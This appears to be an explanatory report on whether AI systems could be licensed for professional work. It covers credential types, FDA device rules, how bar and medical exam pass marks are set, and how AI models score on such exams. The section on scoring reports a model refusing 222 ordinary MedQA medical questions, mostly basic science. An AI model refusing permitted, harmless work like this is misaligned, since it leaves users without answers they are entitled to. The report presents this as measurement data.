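# Licensing AI Systems for Professional Work: Minimum Competence, Exams and Comparison with Humans

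## What a professional licence is and how it could apply to an AI system

A professional licence is legal permission to do work that the law forbids without it. Public authorities grant licences to doctors, lawyers, nurses, psychotherapists and many others, and can restrict or revoke them. Most licence holders had to pass an exam first. AI models now pass several of those exams, including the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-part test for people seeking a physician's licence. Legislatures, regulators and medical associations have therefore begun to argue over whether the law should let a model that passes the medical licensing exam do the work of a doctor.

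How a professional licence could apply to an AI system depends partly on how much of the licensing requirement the exam covers, and partly on what a regulator would require the system to show. The regulator might require it to meet the minimum standard set for a person, or to do the job as well as current practitioners. Medicine has made the most progress on both questions, which also arise in law, psychotherapy and driving.

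### Licences, certifications and registrations

In everyday speech, people mix up three kinds of credential. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes them by whether only holders may use a particular title and whether a person needs the credential before doing the work at all.

| Credential | Reserves the title | Required before doing the work |
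|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | Yes | No |
| Registration | No | Yes |

Registration has the fewest requirements. A building contractor, for example, gives the state a name, an address and a list of services, and the state lists the contractor without checking any training. A certification is a formal statement that someone has met a standard, but uncertified people may do the same work as long as they don't call themselves certified. Private bodies issue many certifications, and a US physician usually has one from a specialty board as well as a state licence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction, in that the law requires a licence for the work but not a certification.

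A credential's name is a poor guide to whether it is a licence. A "certified nurse aide" in the United States generally cannot work in a nursing home without the certificate, so the certificate functions as a licence. People have also begun to use the word "licence" more loosely when they apply it to software. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, used "licensure" in an October 2026 framework for clinical AI. In a footnote quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the AMA explained that it meant permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine.

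Laws also differ in whether they protect titles or acts. In the United Kingdom, a person who uses a designated title such as a physiotherapist's with intent to deceive, without being on the regulator's register, commits a crime, according to the regulator's leaflet, HCPC's *Misuse of title* (2025), which covers several other health professions too. The offence can extend to people who avoid the title but describe their service as "physiotherapy". Ontario's health professions statute lists 14 "controlled acts" that carry a significant risk of harm. A person may perform one only if the statute of their own profession authorises it or a specific exception applies, according to CRTO's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*.

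A title rule governs what a company may call its chatbot. The AMA stated its view on this in a press release headed *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*. A company could obey every such rule by calling its product an assistant. Most of the dispute about licensing AI is over protected acts, such as whether the assistant may prescribe an antibiotic.

Under Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association reproduces, a licence is the right form of regulation when the work meets four conditions: it could seriously harm the public; its practitioners are highly independent and nobody can supervise them closely; its scope is clear enough to tell it apart from other regulated professions; and it does not consist mainly of things that anyone may do. An autonomous medical AI, meaning one that acts in a case without a human approving that case, easily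 meets the conditions on harm and independence. It meets the other two less clearly. A chatbot that explains a blood test is doing something any well-read neighbour may do, and the same chatbot may answer a question about tenancy law a minute later, which makes the scope of its work hard to separate from that of other regulated professions.

### The parts of a human licence

A doctor's licence rests on several kinds of evidence, which the licensing authority collects over a decade or so.

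Medical licensing starts with accredited education. An outside body inspects the medical school's curriculum, teaching and clinical placements, so the licensing authority can infer from a diploma how an applicant spent years of training it did not observe. Graduates of very different schools then take the same exam in knowledge and clinical reasoning, with a pass mark that panels of physicians help to set. The exam covers only a sample of clinical situations because, as Digital Health Insights points out in a comparison with AI testing, nobody can examine a medical student on every situation that might arise. Examiners can still use a graduate's answers to infer, with some confidence, how the graduate would handle questions they did not ask, because they know what kind of training the graduate has had.

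Supervised practice assesses abilities that a written test misses. In a residency, the period of hospital training after medical school, new doctors treat real patients while senior doctors watch, correct them and sometimes take over. This is meant to show that new doctors can apply their knowledge when the patient's history is incomplete, the ward is full and there are no multiple-choice answers to pick from.

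The licensing authority also checks an applicant's character by looking for criminal convictions, professional discipline in other jurisdictions and lies on the application. Character matters because doctors handle narcotics and private information and treat people who cannot protect themselves. An exam cannot replace this check, since a dishonest applicant may still be competent.

Scope of practice sets out which services a licence holder may provide, to whom, and with how much supervision, based on the competence the holder has shown. The Government of Ontario's *Regulated health professions* lists 27 professions, each with its own statute on scope, authorised activities and protected titles. A US physician's licence is much broader. It legally covers both psychiatry and surgery, and the law relies on hospitals, insurers and doctors' own sense of their limits to stop a psychiatrist from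 performing surgery. This arrangement works only if licence holders know what they are bad at, which is a concern when the candidate is an AI model that will attempt almost any task.

The remaining parts operate after the licence has been granted... 

and for as long as the holder keeps it. Continuing education and periodic renewal are meant to show that a doctor who qualified in 1995 has not stopped there. Discipline gives patients somewhere to complain and gives the licensing board power to restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence. It deals with harm after the event, and the threat of it presumably makes doctors more careful before.

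The exam is therefore one of seven parts, and it depends on the others. Almost everyone who takes the USMLE has been through medical school, so people who pass have usually had years of patient contact too, but a model can take the exam without either.

### How medical software reaches patients now

Regulators have so far treated software differently. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much of the software intended for medical purposes as a medical device, a legal category that also includes pacemakers and thermometers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the procedure, which sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class. Their makers generally use the 510(k) route, in which they show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market,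 based on a comparison of intended use, technology and performance. A novel product of low or moderate risk can take the de novo route, and the riskiest products need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. Some software falls outside this system, including certain tools that give professionals a recommendation and let them check the basis for it.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A typical device would mark suspected bleeding on a head scan. It takes one kind of input and gives one of a few outputs, so a tester can collect scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes. The clearance applies to that stated use.

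A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts any text from anyone and can answer the same question differently on different days. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on products built with such models, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the FDA acknowledges that methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these products, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA clears a product for an intended use, and open-ended inputs make it harder to confine the product to that use, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

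Products that change over time are also difficult to regulate. The FDA evaluates a device at one moment and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change usually requires a new submission. In 2022, Congress loosened this rule by allowing a manufacturer to file a plan that lists future modifications and how it will assess them. Changes within the plan need no new submission. This helps with changes the manufacturer can foresee, but less so when the product sends its questions to another company's model, which the FDA has observed may not itself be a medical device and may change rapidly and often.

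The Congressional Research Service found no FDA-authorised generative AI device as of June 2026. In March, the agency had given one patient-facing product a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. In September, MedTech Dive still reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Meanwhile, many people were asking chatbots medical questions. McCarty (2026) wrote in January, in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, that generative AI had largely escaped FDA regulation.

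Device law may still work for general models. The FDA's paper suggests a "competency-based" evaluation, loosely modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials, with benchmark tests first and some form of clinical confirmation after. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, replies that this is essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. If Lenz is right, regulators could test a general model quite thoroughly without creating a licence for it.

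A professional licence also grants legal permission to practise, which passing a test does not. In the US, FDA clearance lets a company sell a product for a stated use, but state law decides who may practise medicine, and drug law requires prescriptions to come from licensed practitioners. Even a model that did very well in testing would still need a licensed human to sign, unless legislators changed the rule. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would change it for prescribing. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) takes that bill as its starting point.

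### The 2018 proposal

At a workshop in 2018, three researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton presented the idea of treating medical AI like a medical provider. Their paper, *Dr. AI, Where Did You Get Your Degree?* (Raff, Lantzy and Maier, 2019), was published in a book the following year. It concerns software that keeps learning after its release. They argued that drugs and ordinary devices stay the same while a regulator examines them, whereas doctors change throughout their careers, and society already has a way of regulating doctors.

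Raff and colleagues extended the comparison to most parts of a licence. They wanted accredited methods for collecting and checking training data in place of an accredited medical school. The data would cover patients of varied age and build, images from several makers' scanners, and outcomes that matter clinically. They had seen the need for such checks in a data science competition that their firm helped to run. Information about which hospital had labelled a set of heart scans strongly predicted a heart measurement, although it had no diagnostic value. A model could therefore have appeared competent by learning to recognise the hospital.

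After release, review boards would track patient outcomes, require updates, much as doctors must continue their education, and penalise the producer or withdraw the product if it did harm. Products would gain autonomy in stages, as doctors do between intern and specialist, though some might always remain tools. Developers might have to carry a form of malpractice insurance. The three also rejected the then-popular demand that medical AI be able to explain its decisions. They wrote that regulators of medical products had traditionally asked whether a product was safe and effective and had not insisted on knowing how it worked.

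The scheme does not include a licensing exam. Raff and colleagues rely on the quality of the training data, trials and results for patients. The exam became central to the discussion only in 2023, when the general press reported claims that ChatGPT and other language models had passed the USMLE. Those claims made the comparison with doctors vivid and drew attention to the only part of a licence that a model can attempt in a few hours.

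### A floor or a comparison

In the 2018 paper, Raff and colleagues also complained that people keep raising the standard for machines, often refusing to trust one that is only as good as a human, even where it is faster or where a poor or rural community would otherwise have no care.

A floor standard is a fixed level of performance that every candidate must reach, however well others perform. In a driving test, for example, the examiner passes everyone who drives safely enough.

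A comparative standard measures a candidate against the performance of others, for example by requiring it to be "at least as good as human practitioners". The result therefore depends on whom the candidate is compared with.

A system can pass one of these standards and fail the other. A model might meet the minimum for new doctors and still do worse than the doctors its patients see today, since most doctors perform well above the minimum. In a place with a very weak health service, a model might improve on the care patients get now and still fall below the minimum. Both standards already appear in proposals for licensing AI. The proposal that Trang (2025) describes in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* uses minimum performance thresholds, while the test in a model bill that Nonalgorithmic quotes is whether the system matches "a reasonably prudent human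 healthcare provider". Licensing authorities have long applied the minimum standard to human applicants, so a new doctor has to be good enough to practise but need not outperform anyone.

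## Minimum competence and the human licensing exam

Minimum competence is the least knowledge and skill someone needs to practise without supervision at acceptable risk to the public. Nobody can measure it directly, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but a licensing authority still has to pass or fail every applicant. To set the pass mark, exam bodies usually find out what new practitioners do, decide how much of the exam to give each part of the work, write questions, and ask a panel of practitioners how a barely competent newcomer would do on them.

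The US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, is the clearest example of the process because its makers have just rebuilt it. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, writes the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores* lists 41 states and other US jurisdictions that use it. Most are moving to a new version, the NextGen UBE, between July 2026 and July 2028.

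### From the job to the questions

The process starts with a practice analysis, a survey of what newly licensed people do. For the new bar exam, NCBE collected data on how often lawyers in their first three years perform various tasks and how critical each one is (*The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026). Expert panels used the results to choose eight areas of law, such as contracts and evidence, and seven skills, such as legal research and advising clients.

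A blueprint then fixes how much each part counts, so that the exam doesn't change in emphasis from year to year. On the NextGen UBE, 120 standalone multiple-choice questions count for 49% of the score. Six sets of questions, each about one client's situation, count for 21%, and three longer tasks, in which the candidate works from a file of documents and legal sources, count for 30%.

An exam can't reproduce a trial that lasts weeks, so question writers take one decision from it and ask, for example, what the defence lawyer should do after the prosecutor puts a certain question to a witness. Michael Kane, then NCBE's director of research, explained how they choose such decisions in The Bar Examiner's *The Role of Licensure Tests*. A mistake has to matter, so they leave out scheduling and record keeping and favour problems that are rare but harmful if missed. Graders also have to be able to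 score the answer consistently, so exams tend to test knowledge and reasoning rather than work such as negotiation, where two experts may disagree about who did well.

The USMLE consists of three exams. According to its score guidelines (USMLE, 2024), Step 1 covers the science behind medicine, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers what a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers unsupervised practice.

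### How judges set the pass mark

Exam organisers usually set the pass mark for multiple-choice questions with the Angoff method. Judges who know the profession imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. A judge who finds this hard can instead imagine 100 such candidates and guess how many would get the question right, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

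Suppose three doctors judge an exam of four questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a typical heart attack | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Choose an antibiotic for pneumonia | 60% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Interpret an unusual blood test | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Adjust a drug dose for kidney failure | 70% | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| Expected number of right answers | 2.70 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.55 |

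By these estimates, a barely competent doctor would get 2.55 questions right on average, or just under 64%. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate would need three to pass. On a 200-question exam with the same average ratings, the pass mark would be 128. Judge A's ratings alone would have set it at 135, and Judge C's at 115.

Judges usually discuss their ratings and then rate again. Judge C may have assumed that new doctors rarely adjust doses for kidney failure. If the other two explain that new doctors do it every week, and C raises that estimate from 50% to 65%, the total rises to 2.60 and the pass mark on the long exam rises by two questions to 130, without any new information about the candidates.

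In May 2025, NCBE ran such an exercise over three days for the new bar exam, with a panel of 84 people from 40 jurisdictions, including practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar admission staff. Schwartz (2025), who manages NCBE's psychometrics department, reports that the panel first agreed on a description of the "minimally qualified candidate". This person knows the core legal concepts, spots the significant issues, does basic research and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance in complex analysis and professional judgement. A law licence lets its holder practise alone, so this standard presumably relies on new lawyers to notice when they need help and seek it.

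For written answers, the judges instead read real candidates' answers and picked two for each question that seemed only just good enough. Trained graders had already marked these answers, but the judges didn't know the marks. The threshold for each question was set between the two marks. On the last day, the judges said what range of pass marks and failure rates they would find reasonable, which is known as the Hofstee method. NCBE used their replies to check the earlier results. The panel therefore considered how many people would fail, although in principle a floor standard does not depend on that.

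The main objection to the Angoff method, raised in *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, is that it is practically impossible to estimate how likely a barely acceptable candidate is to get a given question right. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, judges may also have quite different candidates in mind, and specialists may not know what a generalist would know.

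There is no independently correct pass mark to compare with one set by the Angoff method. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had 16 nursing professors apply the method to two practice versions of the Korean nursing exam. The professors set pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8, while the traditional mark was 60% of the total score. Korea may have been licensing unready nurses, or professors may expect too much of beginners, and the method provides no way to tell which.

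### Errors near the pass mark

Even with a well-chosen pass mark, some competent candidates fail and some incompetent ones pass, because a score depends partly on which questions come up. The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between a candidate's score on one sitting and their "true score", the average they would get over many equivalent sittings. For Step 2 CK, USMLE gives a standard error of about 5 points, on a scale that runs to 300.

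The pass mark for Step 2 CK is now 218. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate with a true score of 223 will score below 218 about one time in six (a false fail), and a candidate with a true score of 213 will reach 218 about as often (a false pass). Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails, and lowering it does the reverse. A longer exam would reduce both but would be a greater burden on candidates.

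Retakes help both candidates. The weaker one has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, even without learning anything in between. The stronger one will almost certainly pass within four attempts. A generous retake policy therefore means that most false fails only delay a competent candidate, but it also increases the number of incompetent candidates who eventually pass.

Measurement error matters more when many people score near the pass mark. Few students at US and Canadian medical schools do, with only 4% scoring below 220 on their first attempt at Step 2 CK between mid-2021 and mid-2024. On the bar exam, the pass mark falls among the most common scores. In a full trial of the new bar exam in January 2026, NCBE found a mean of 617.5 on a scale from 500 to 750, and it recommends that states set their pass marks between 610 and 620. The standard error was 11.5 points,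 which is wider than the recommended range. A candidate with a true score of 615 would pass about two times in three in a state with a pass mark of 610, and about one time in three in a state with a pass mark of 620.

NCBE considers this precision good enough for pass-or-fail decisions. The exam's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates, was 0.87 in the trial. NCBE notes that values above 0.90 are generally considered strong. However, nobody's licence depended on the trial, and candidates who prepare harder for the real exam may score further from the pass mark.

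### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Bar examiners add up the scores on the parts of the exam and compare only the total with the pass mark. This is called compensatory scoring because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. In the older UBE, according to NCBE, the multiple-choice section counts for 50%, the essays for 30% and the practical tasks for 20%. Leaving aside the exam's scaling, a candidate who gets 80% on the multiple choice, 50% on the essays and 25% on the practical tasks would total 60%, the same as someone who gets 60% on every part, even though the first candidate may be unable to draft a usable document for a client.

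A gap in one subject may also not show in the overall score. The new exam divides its standalone multiple-choice questions about equally among eight areas of law. Someone who gets every evidence question wrong and 80% of the others right still scores about 70% on those questions.

Examiners could require a pass in every subject, but a test of one subject has to be short, so its results are less precise. If a competent candidate has an 84% chance of passing each of eight short tests, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all eight is only about 25%. In medicine, applicants must pass all three Steps of the USMLE, but within each Step strong answers can make up for weak ones.

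Compensatory scoring is safer when people who are good at one part of the exam tend to be good at the others. NCBE looked for this pattern in its trial data and found one dominant factor behind the scores on different kinds of question, which it uses to justify reporting a single total. This finding is about law graduates, who have all taken broadly similar courses.

### Different pass marks for the same exam

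States that use the same bar exam disagree on what score shows minimum competence. On the older Uniform Bar Exam, a score of 265 passes in Minnesota and Missouri but fails in New York and Texas.

| Pass mark on the older UBE | Some of the jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 260 | Alabama, Minnesota, Missouri, Utah |
| 264 | Indiana |
| 266 | Illinois, New Jersey, New York |
| 268 | Michigan |
| 270 | Colorado, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas |

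Differences in local law can't explain this, because the exam doesn't test local law. States that want to test it do so separately.

States also change their passing marks. NCBE records that Alaska lowered its mark from 280 to 270 in 2023, and Colorado from 276 to 270. Washington's supreme court cut the mark to 260 for the state's last sitting of the old exam, in February 2026. It also let people who had scored between 260 and 265 since July 2020 apply for admission without retaking the exam, although the earlier rule had treated those scores as failing to show minimum competence.

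Oklahoma's judges adopted the exam unanimously but set its first pass mark, 264, by only six votes to three, according to an opinion of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2024) on lowering the mark. The majority in that opinion denied that a lower mark would make it easier for weaker students to enter the profession. It reasoned partly that graduates who hope to work across the region already have a reason to aim higher, because New Mexico and Missouri accept 260 but Texas, Colorado and Arkansas require 270. That is a sensible consideration for a court, but it has little to do with how much law a lawyer needs to know to practise safely.

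States still disagree about the passing score on the new exam. NCBE's suggested conversion, reprinted in The Bar Examiner (2025), adds 350 points to old scores from 260 to 270, so 260 becomes 610 and 270 becomes 620. Among the states listed in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*, Iowa and Missouri have chosen 610, while Ohio and Pennsylvania have chosen 620. Illinois required 266 on the old exam, which converts to 616, but it has chosen 620. If scores follow a bell curve with the mean and spread of the January trial, about one candidate in eight falls between 610 and 620.

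The pass mark in medicine depends on the same kind of judgement, but this is harder to see because the USMLE programme recommends one mark for the whole country. Its management committee raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218 in July 2025, after considering the views of outside panels of physicians and educators, surveys of groups such as residency directors and examinees, trends in performance and the precision of the scores (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025). Based on recent scores, the change would fail perhaps one or two more in every hundred first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools.

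### From answers to a licence

A carefully set pass mark doesn't show that passing the exam is a good reason to license someone. That is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. Kane writes the interpretation out as a chain of inferences and looks for the weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

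Scoring turns a candidate's answers into a number, on the assumption that the answer key is right and that graders apply the same criteria to everyone. In the January trial of the bar exam, two graders independently marked each written answer. They agreed, within a set tolerance, on 97% of the drafting exercises but only 77% of the longest tasks. Problems at this stage are fairly easy to find and fix. NCBE also found one grader whose criteria didn't match the marking guide, and corrected the scores.

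Generalisation is the inference from a score on the exam's questions to ability across the whole field. It assumes that the questions are a fair sample and that there are enough of them. But people perform surprisingly unevenly, even on similar tasks. A student may research one legal issue very well and miss the point of a related one. Kane, in The Bar Examiner, recalls that the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) spent three years trying to build a reliable test in which students examined real patients. When two observers each watched the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no better than chance. Using many short questions solves much of this problem, which is a good reason to use them even though they look so unlike practice.

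Extrapolation is the step from ability on exam questions to performance at work. It assumes that the tested skills carry over, and that anything the exam leaves out is unimportant or covered by another part of the licence. Kane makes a modest claim for this step. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it doesn't make anyone a good negotiator. A low score is therefore good evidence that someone isn't ready, while a high score rules out only that particular deficiency. Education and character checks have to supply the rest of the evidence. This argument is about people, and Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for language models.

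The last inference, implications, goes from expected performance to the decision to license. It assumes that the pass mark is in the right place and that turning away those below it does more good than harm. Kane thought a pass mark could easily be too high. The exam covers only some of the abilities a lawyer needs, so raising the mark may exclude people who would practise well, and may not make those who pass any better as lawyers.

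### Whether scores predict performance at work

The obvious way to test the extrapolation is to check whether people with higher exam scores later do better work. Kane doubted that anyone could do this properly. No good measure exists of the quality of lawyers' work across all the settings in which they practise. People who fail never get to practise, so nobody can compare their work with that of people who pass, the comparison that matters most for a licensing exam. Kane therefore defended the bar exam as a measure of critical abilities rather than a forecast of later performance.

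Researchers in medicine have tried to link licensing exam results to patient outcomes, because hospitals record deaths. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* summarizes a 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues of doctors who had trained outside the United States. It reports that doctors with poorer results on the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) had higher mortality among their patients a decade later. It also notes that Norcini's team implied a causal link without discussing causation directly. The team could not assign patients to doctors at random.

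A larger study by Norcini and colleagues (2024) covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for serious conditions such as heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. The odds that a patient died in hospital were 5.5% lower when the doctor's average USMLE score was one standard deviation higher. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. In a sample of 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, they estimated the reduction in the odds at 6% (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

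About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died in hospital, so a 6% reduction in the odds means about 25 deaths instead of 27. The difference is small for any one patient but considerable across a country. Other factors mattered more than exam scores. The hospital accounted for about 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and the doctor for about 5%. After adjustment for exam scores and other factors, patients of doctors trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates, a larger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation on the exam.

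The reanalysis uses the same data as the 2024 study, so it isn't an independent replication. Researchers at the NBME, which helps run the exam, carried it out. They could not adjust for staffing levels or years in practice, and the doctors with better scores may simply have worked in better-equipped hospitals. Every doctor in the data had passed, however, and Abulela and colleagues point out that leaving out the lowest scorers probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

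They also didn't look for a score below which deaths rise sharply. Their result is evidence that the USMLE measures something that matters to patients, but it doesn't show that 218, or any other score, separates safe doctors from unsafe ones. If patients do slightly better with every step up in score, there may be no natural boundary, and someone has to choose where to set the pass mark.

Some studies link exam results to other outcomes. The British study of sanctions found that poor results in two postgraduate medical exams predicted later action against doctors over their fitness to practise. Abulela and colleagues cite earlier US research relating USMLE scores to disciplinary action and to supervisors' ratings of emergency medicine residents. They also cite a 2019 study by Sharma and colleagues, whose title calls Step 2 CK the best predictor of performance in an internal medicine residency.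 Residency ratings come sooner after the exam than patient deaths do, but they are more subjective, and supervisors may be rating the same book knowledge that the exam tests.

### The dispute over the bar exam

Evidence of this kind is much weaker for lawyers. In Nevada, researchers compared new lawyers' bar exam scores with ratings from supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam Study Findings* (2023) reports that 37% of a pool of 1,414 lawyers with one to five years' experience took part. The resulting article, *Putting the Bar to the Test*, describes itself as the first study to measure how bar scores relate to a new lawyer's effectiveness. Both the multiple-choice and essay scores had little relationship with the ratings.

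This result is evidence against the exam, but it isn't conclusive. All the lawyers had passed, so the study can't show how those who failed would have done. More than 60% of the pool didn't take part, and colleagues' ratings are a rough measure of legal work. The finding weakens the case for high pass marks more than the case for having an exam at all. If scores among people who passed are almost unrelated to the quality of their work, it is hard to see what the public gains from a pass mark of 270 rather than 260.

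AccessLex's *Bar Examinations and Bar Passage* reproduces a critic's argument that the bar exam makes applicants memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, and then admits lawyers who can't interview a client or negotiate. The critic adds that white and minority candidates pass at different rates, and that nobody can defend such a disparity without showing that the exam measures what new lawyers need.

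NCBE has responded to the complaint about memorising largely through the new exam, which draws its content from the practice analysis, gives more weight to practical work, and supplies the legal sources for some questions so that candidates needn't recall everything. NCBE also checked whether men and women of equal overall ability did differently on particular questions, and found no systematic bias. It had too few candidates to run the same check by race. In the January trial, white candidates averaged 65% per question and Black candidates 54%. The gap doesn't prove bias, since the groups may have had unequal schooling or time to prepare, but it makes the critics' demand for evidence of validity more pressing.

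Deborah Merritt, the main author of a well-known study of what new lawyers need, questioned the new pass mark in the ABA Journal. She asked whether the panel that set it had taken the exam themselves. NCBE replied that each panellist had completed one of four overlapping samples of it. Merritt also asked how NCBE's advisers had weighed protecting the public from bad lawyers against the need for enough lawyers.

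Nevada has decided to overhaul its licensing system, and UC Law SF, where two of the study's researchers work, says their findings contributed directly to that decision. States that keep the exam will have to wait for comparable evidence on the new version, because its first candidates sat it in July 2026 and have barely started to practise.

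## What an exam score shows about an AI model

The argument for licensing a person on the basis of exam answers has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. A regulator that licensed an AI model on its exam results would need all four to hold for the model as well. Careful testing can make scoring and generalisation fairly sound. But extrapolation, the step from exam questions to performance at work, and the choice of pass mark both depend on facts about people that may not be true of a model.

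### Scores since 2023

No AI system had taken the USMLE when MedPage Today announced in January 2023 that AI had passed it. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the live questions are secret and that researchers had used substitutes. Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT 305 sample questions that the USMLE programme had published, and declared it "comfortably within the passing range", which starts at roughly 60% correct. However, ChatGPT had given no clear answer to about a third of the Step 1 questions. The USMLE marks a missing answer as wrong, and by that rule ChatGPT got 36% on Step 1, 57% on Step 2 CK and 55% on Step 3.

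Yaneva and colleagues then gave the same version of ChatGPT all 377 sample questions three times. It scored between 61% and 72% on Steps 1 and 2 CK, which they considered consistent with a pass. On Step 3 it scored 58%, 59% and 64%. They were more cautious about that result because the Step 3 sample questions are easier than the live ones and leave out the exam's simulation component.

Later models did much better. In early 2025, researchers in Lebanon gave 119 official Step 1 sample questions to the free versions of five chatbots. Scores ranged from 72% for DeepSeek to 92% for Grok, according to *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2026). *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam, with no significant differences between them.

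Instead of the official samples, most researchers use MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the USMLE. Yaneva and colleagues note that its compilers took the vast majority of the questions from test-preparation websites. GPT-4 answered 86% correctly in 2023. By April 2026, the top ten models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) all scored between 95.9% and 96.5%. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, ranked first, ahead of several much newer models. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

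Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on MedQA in September 2026. The best four scored between 94.0% and 94.7%, which is too close to rank them and leaves little room for improvement. The paper cites a score of 87% for human experts. All 12 of its main models missed the same 12 MedQA questions, and some of the official answers may be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used a newer model to audit the 107 questions that every model missed across four medical benchmarks, and it flagged the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them.

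### Turning a model's answers into a score

A human candidate takes an exam under fixed rules about what counts as an answer. Researchers who test a model choose those rules themselves, and their choice can determine the result. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) reports how four models performed on MedQA. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 222 of the 1,273 questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, as they would on the USMLE, it scored 79.7%, the lowest of the four models. If refusals are excluded, it scored 96.6%, the highest.

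The refused questions weren't especially hard. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed. About nine in ten of the refusals were on Step 1 questions, which cover basic science. The higher score better measures what the model knows, while the lower one better measures how often a user would get a correct answer.

A model's total score can also stay fairly stable while its answers to individual questions change. In the 2023 test by Yaneva and colleagues, ChatGPT got 76 of the 377 questions, about 20%, right on some runs and wrong on others. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so its total on each Step varied by no more than about five percentage points. Human scores vary between sittings too, so a shift of that size isn't alarming. But a patient who asks a question once gets only one answer, and a stable total doesn't show whether the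 model would give the same answer again.

The Lebanese researchers tested consistency differently, by asking "Are you sure?" twice after every answer. Grok never changed its answer. Copilot changed seven of its 119 answers, and its score rose from 85% to 90%. This test measures how a chatbot reacts to doubt within one conversation, which may differ from how much its answers vary between fresh conversations.

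An exam body could solve most of these problems by using secret questions, deciding in advance how many times to run the model and how to treat refusals, and converting the result to the official scale. The conversion matters because 60% is only roughly equivalent to a pass. USMLE scores and pass marks aren't percentages, and the percentage a candidate needs depends on how hard the questions are.

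### Questions the model may have seen before

If a candidate has already seen the exam questions, the score no longer shows how well the candidate knows the rest of the field. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and copies of MedQA's questions are widespread on the web. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data "contamination".

The effect can be drastic. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) recounts a test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added after that date.

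In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 showed no such collapse on sample USMLE questions, scoring around 60% or better on most runs. The questions came out after its training, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to detect memorised questions directly. They showed each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the question that went with them. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. The best model reconstructed 27% of the questions and the weakest 9%. On average, the 12 models correctly answered 88% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81% of those they couldn't.

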